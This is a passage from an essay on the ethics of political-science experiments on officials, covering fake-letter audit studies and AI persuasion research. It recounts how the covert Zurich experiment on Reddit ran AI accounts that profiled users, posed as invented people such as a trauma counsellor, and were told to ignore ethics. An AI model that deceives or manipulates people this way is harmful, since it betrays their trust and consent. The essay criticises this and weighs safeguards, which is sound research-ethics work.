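APSA quotes the 2014 edition of Canada's national policy, the Tri-Council Policy Statement, which also allows researchers to study a government's or company's practices critically without the organisation's permission. The policy accepts that such research may harm public figures, because the public may have a compelling interest in the results. APSA adds that researchers may still need permission from the individuals they deal with.

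The Canadian policy, like APSA's exception, is about criticism. A researcher who gives false arguments to a deputy minister just to see what happens is not assessing her department. Testing whether the department can resist manipulation comes closer to an assessment, since citizens have an interest in the answer.

### Letters from people who don't exist

Political scientists have often experimented on officials without telling them. In a typical audit experiment, researchers send officials letters or emails from invented people and randomly vary a detail, such as the sender's apparent race. A difference in reply rates shows how that detail affects whether officials respond. Costa (2017), in *How Responsive are Political Elites?*, counted more than 50 audit experiments since 2011. She combined the results of 41 that measured replies to constituents, 33 of them in the United States and the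 rest in China, Germany, South Africa and the European Union.

Officials replied to 53% of the messages on average, with rates ranging from 19% to 79% between experiments. Senders from racial or ethnic minorities were almost 10 percentage points less likely to receive a reply. The best argument for the deception is that officials who knew about the test would presumably answer everyone, so voters would not learn about this unequal treatment.

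One email is also a small burden on any one office, and writing to officials is a normal part of politics. EGAP (2020), a network of researchers who mainly run field experiments, points out that political scientists are citizens with their own stake in politics. But unlike most citizens, researchers running these experiments may send thousands of letters under false names.

These experiments take up officials' time. If officials reply to 53% of 5,000 messages and each reply takes ten minutes, the experiment uses about 440 hours of public time. Some officials can't choose to ignore the messages. Costa left out a Swedish experiment because Swedish law requires officials to answer, and almost all of them did. Offices that discover fake letters may take real constituents less seriously. Letters that argue for a policy, like those Kreps and Kriner sent, may also mislead legislators about what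 voters want.

Desposato (2018), in *Subjects and Scholars’ Views on the Ethics of Political Science Field Experiments*, asked members of the public and scholars to judge two hypothetical experiments with randomly varied details. Both groups reacted badly to deception and to a lack of consent, especially when it was unclear whether the research had a good aim. In some cases, half of the respondents said they would rather not be in a typical field experiment without their consent. This reluctance matters because, under APSA's principles, consent is most needed when people would plausibly refuse it.

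Desposato did not survey officials, whose views may differ. They may mind such experiments less than other people do if they see answering letters as their duty, or they may mind more because fake letters waste their staff's time.

Deception is harder to justify in a persuasion experiment than in a test for discrimination. An official who knows she is being tested can hide a prejudice by answering every letter, but she can't easily stop a good argument from persuading her. Chatbots had large effects on lay subjects who knew they were in a study. But disclosing the chatbot's aim and instructions halved the effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Officials could agree in advance that some advisers will be one-sided, without learning which ones. This may make them a little more suspicious than usual, but it lets them choose whether to take part.

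### Covert chatbots on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. They secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 comments from 33 of the accounts.

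For each post, the researchers' software generated 16 possible replies, had a language model pick the best one, and published it after a random delay. The software tailored some replies to the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which other models had guessed from earlier posts. At least some of the chatbots had instructions to ignore the ethical implications of what they wrote.

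The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. Users objected to the secrecy, the invented identities and the profiling. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the draft paper disappeared from public view, and the principal investigator received a formal warning.

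Jaidka and Ahmed checked the chatbots' comments for claims about the writer's identity, such as being a lawyer, a trauma counsellor or an immigrant, and found them in 43%. About 65% appealed to direct experience, while only 4% claimed formal credentials. Three-quarters cited outside sources such as laws or research. Compared with arguments people had written on the same forum, the chatbots' comments were more adversarial and relied more on outside sources than on experience.

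These figures describe the comments, so they can't show whether the invented identities persuaded anyone. The public data also don't record which model or instructions produced each comment. Users can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, and the accounts reportedly earned between 6 and 12 deltas each. Unlike most ministers, though, people on this forum have asked others to argue with them.

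The experiment deceived users about who was writing to them, what the writers were doing and what had happened in the writers' lives. Because the users were private people, the researchers could not appeal to APSA's exception for powerful people. They might have had a better claim to it if they had targeted ministers, but the likely effect on politics would then have been a stronger reason to object. APSA gives reproducing campaign advertisements on Facebook as an example of a low-risk intervention, but only if the researchers add no false or misleading information and the scale is too small to change an election. A false story from a supposed trauma counsellor could fail both tests if it reached a health minister, because she can change policy by herself.

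### Results that could help a manipulator

Research is dual-use if people can use it for both good and harmful ends. A study of what persuades ministers could help their staff protect them, but it could also help a lobbyist or a foreign intelligence service influence them.

The UK AI Security Institute doesn't allow its researchers to share transcripts of persuasion experiments with third parties. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, this is because transcripts often contain personal data and because someone could use transcripts annotated with persuasion outcomes to train more persuasive models. The team published 24 example conversations, along with measures computed from the rest so that others could check the results.

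The concern about training is realistic, since in *Levers* a model trained on earlier conversations made open-source chatbots more persuasive. People may gain less from reviewing earlier conversations. The coached debaters could review theirs, but their 1.0-point improvement was not statistically significant.

Two hundred officials with six conversations each would produce only 1,200 transcripts, far fewer than the number of conversations in *Levers*. With officials, the greater danger may be what a single transcript reveals about the person in it.

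APSA says that researchers who share material should remove enough detail that even well-informed people can't tell who said what. A transcript in which an officer describes commanding a submarine base may never meet that standard. Freedom-of-information requests, court orders and hacking could also expose data that researchers meant to keep private. It is therefore safest for researchers to delete transcripts after extracting the measures they need, although nobody could then check those measures against the originals.

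The risk also depends on the research question. Finding that a warning halves a chatbot's influence mostly helps people trying to protect officials, whereas finding the best argument for turning air force officers against their own ministry mostly helps those trying to influence them.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest safeguard is to avoid issues that officials may soon decide. Researchers could ask officials whether an invented country should buy a radar system, or whether a real government was right to buy one 20 years ago. But officials have no public position to defend on an invented country's purchase, so they could look easier to persuade than they are. With an old decision, they could look harder to persuade than they are if everyone knows how it turned out.

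Using real issues that are not currently up for decision is a compromise. Researchers could ask the officials' institution to remove any proposal likely to come up for decision within a year, since most of a conversation's effect on lay subjects had faded by then. This would exclude many of the most important issues, and an unexpected event could still make one of the remaining issues urgent. A long power cut, for example, could force a minister to make decisions about hospital fuel reserves.

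Researchers can reduce the remaining risk by having equal numbers of officials hear each side. But if they assigned five members of one committee by coin toss, there would be a 37.5% chance that at least four heard the same side. Splitting each committee as evenly as possible would prevent this with almost no loss of realism, although members who compared the advice they received might realise that the advisers were taking sides.

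Researchers could restrict the chatbot to true claims. It can be persuasive without saying anything false, so this needn't ruin the experiment, but the restriction is hard to enforce. In the most persuasive arrangement in *Levers*, the chatbot made 22.5 claims per conversation. If errors were independent, about 20% of such conversations would contain at least one error at 99% accuracy, and about 68% would at 95% accuracy. Researchers could limit the chatbot to a list of pre-checked facts, but it might then have no answer to an unexpected objection. They would also learn little about a manipulator who was willing to lie. Participants would still need to hear the other side afterwards, since a case built only on true facts can be one-sided.

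*Debriefing and correction.* In the worked design with 200 officials, researchers correct one-sided arguments straight away, so they cannot measure how long an uncorrected effect lasts. If they waited three months, an official might act on a one-sided argument in the meantime. Immediate correction is the better choice for serving officials, and researchers could run the longer test with lay participants or retired officials. Correction may not fully undo the effect, because people sometimes keep relying on a claim after learning that it was wrong. Researchers should therefore offer more information to anyone whose views are still far from their original views after the correction.

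A defence ministry can help oversee experiments on its own officers because, unlike a university committee, it knows which decisions are coming up and what the officers must not discuss. But officers may answer more carefully if they think their superiors are watching, and a ministry may want to suppress embarrassing results. APSA warns that political elites may use approval procedures to block research that threatens their power. The ministry should therefore be able to veto topics and delay sessions for security reasons, but should not see individual answers or decide whether the results are published.

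Researchers could release the results in stages. They could first give them to the people responsible for protecting officials, then publish the average effects, and share the transcripts and most effective prompts only with approved researchers. Software researchers often do something similar when they give a company time to fix a flaw before they announce it. A minister's office can't remove her susceptibility to persuasion the way a company fixes a flaw, but it could use the time to arrange warnings and independent checks. Staged release doesn't make the experiment less realistic. However, it prevents outsiders from fully checking the findings and gives the government early access to knowledge about persuasion that it could use on other people.

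Researchers should calculate how many officials a study needs and recruit no more than that. In a list of open questions about research that may affect real politics, APSA asked whether studies should have only the minimum necessary statistical power. A smaller study exposes fewer officials to influence, but one that is too small is also ethically problematic, because it takes officials' time and exposes them to influence without giving a useful answer.

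### The risk of not studying the question

Someone who wants to manipulate a minister needs no ethics approval and has no reason to publish the results. If researchers avoid the subject, governments will have to guess which protections work, and some reasonable guesses are wrong. For example, a prominent label saying that a chatbot was an AI did not reduce its influence on lay participants, so a ministry that relied on such labels might wrongly believe they made it safer.

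Jaidka and Ahmed make a similar argument for studying the Reddit comments. They say ignoring covert uses of AI means debating persuasion in the abstract while the systems continue to develop. This is a good reason to analyse the Zurich chatbots' comments, now that they are public, but it doesn't justify repeating the experiment.

The argument supports experiments that officials consent to much more than covert ones. If officials agree to talk to one-sided advisers about inactive issues, researchers can test whether they can be persuaded and whether a warning protects them. A covert experiment on a live bill would be more realistic, but it would risk changing the law for the sake of a more precise estimate. If officials found out, they might also refuse to take part in later research.

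Researchers may recover some of that realism by studying tools that governments are adopting anyway. APSA says studying another organisation's intervention doesn't usually raise the concern about impact, provided the researchers didn't set up the organisation for that purpose and still consider the wider effects. A department that plans to give all its staff an AI assistant could introduce it to randomly chosen teams first. Researchers could then compare the teams' policy memos to see whether the assistant had shifted their recommendations. No honest department would knowingly introduce a biased assistant, so this approach could detect an accidental slant but not show how officials would respond to deliberate persuasion.
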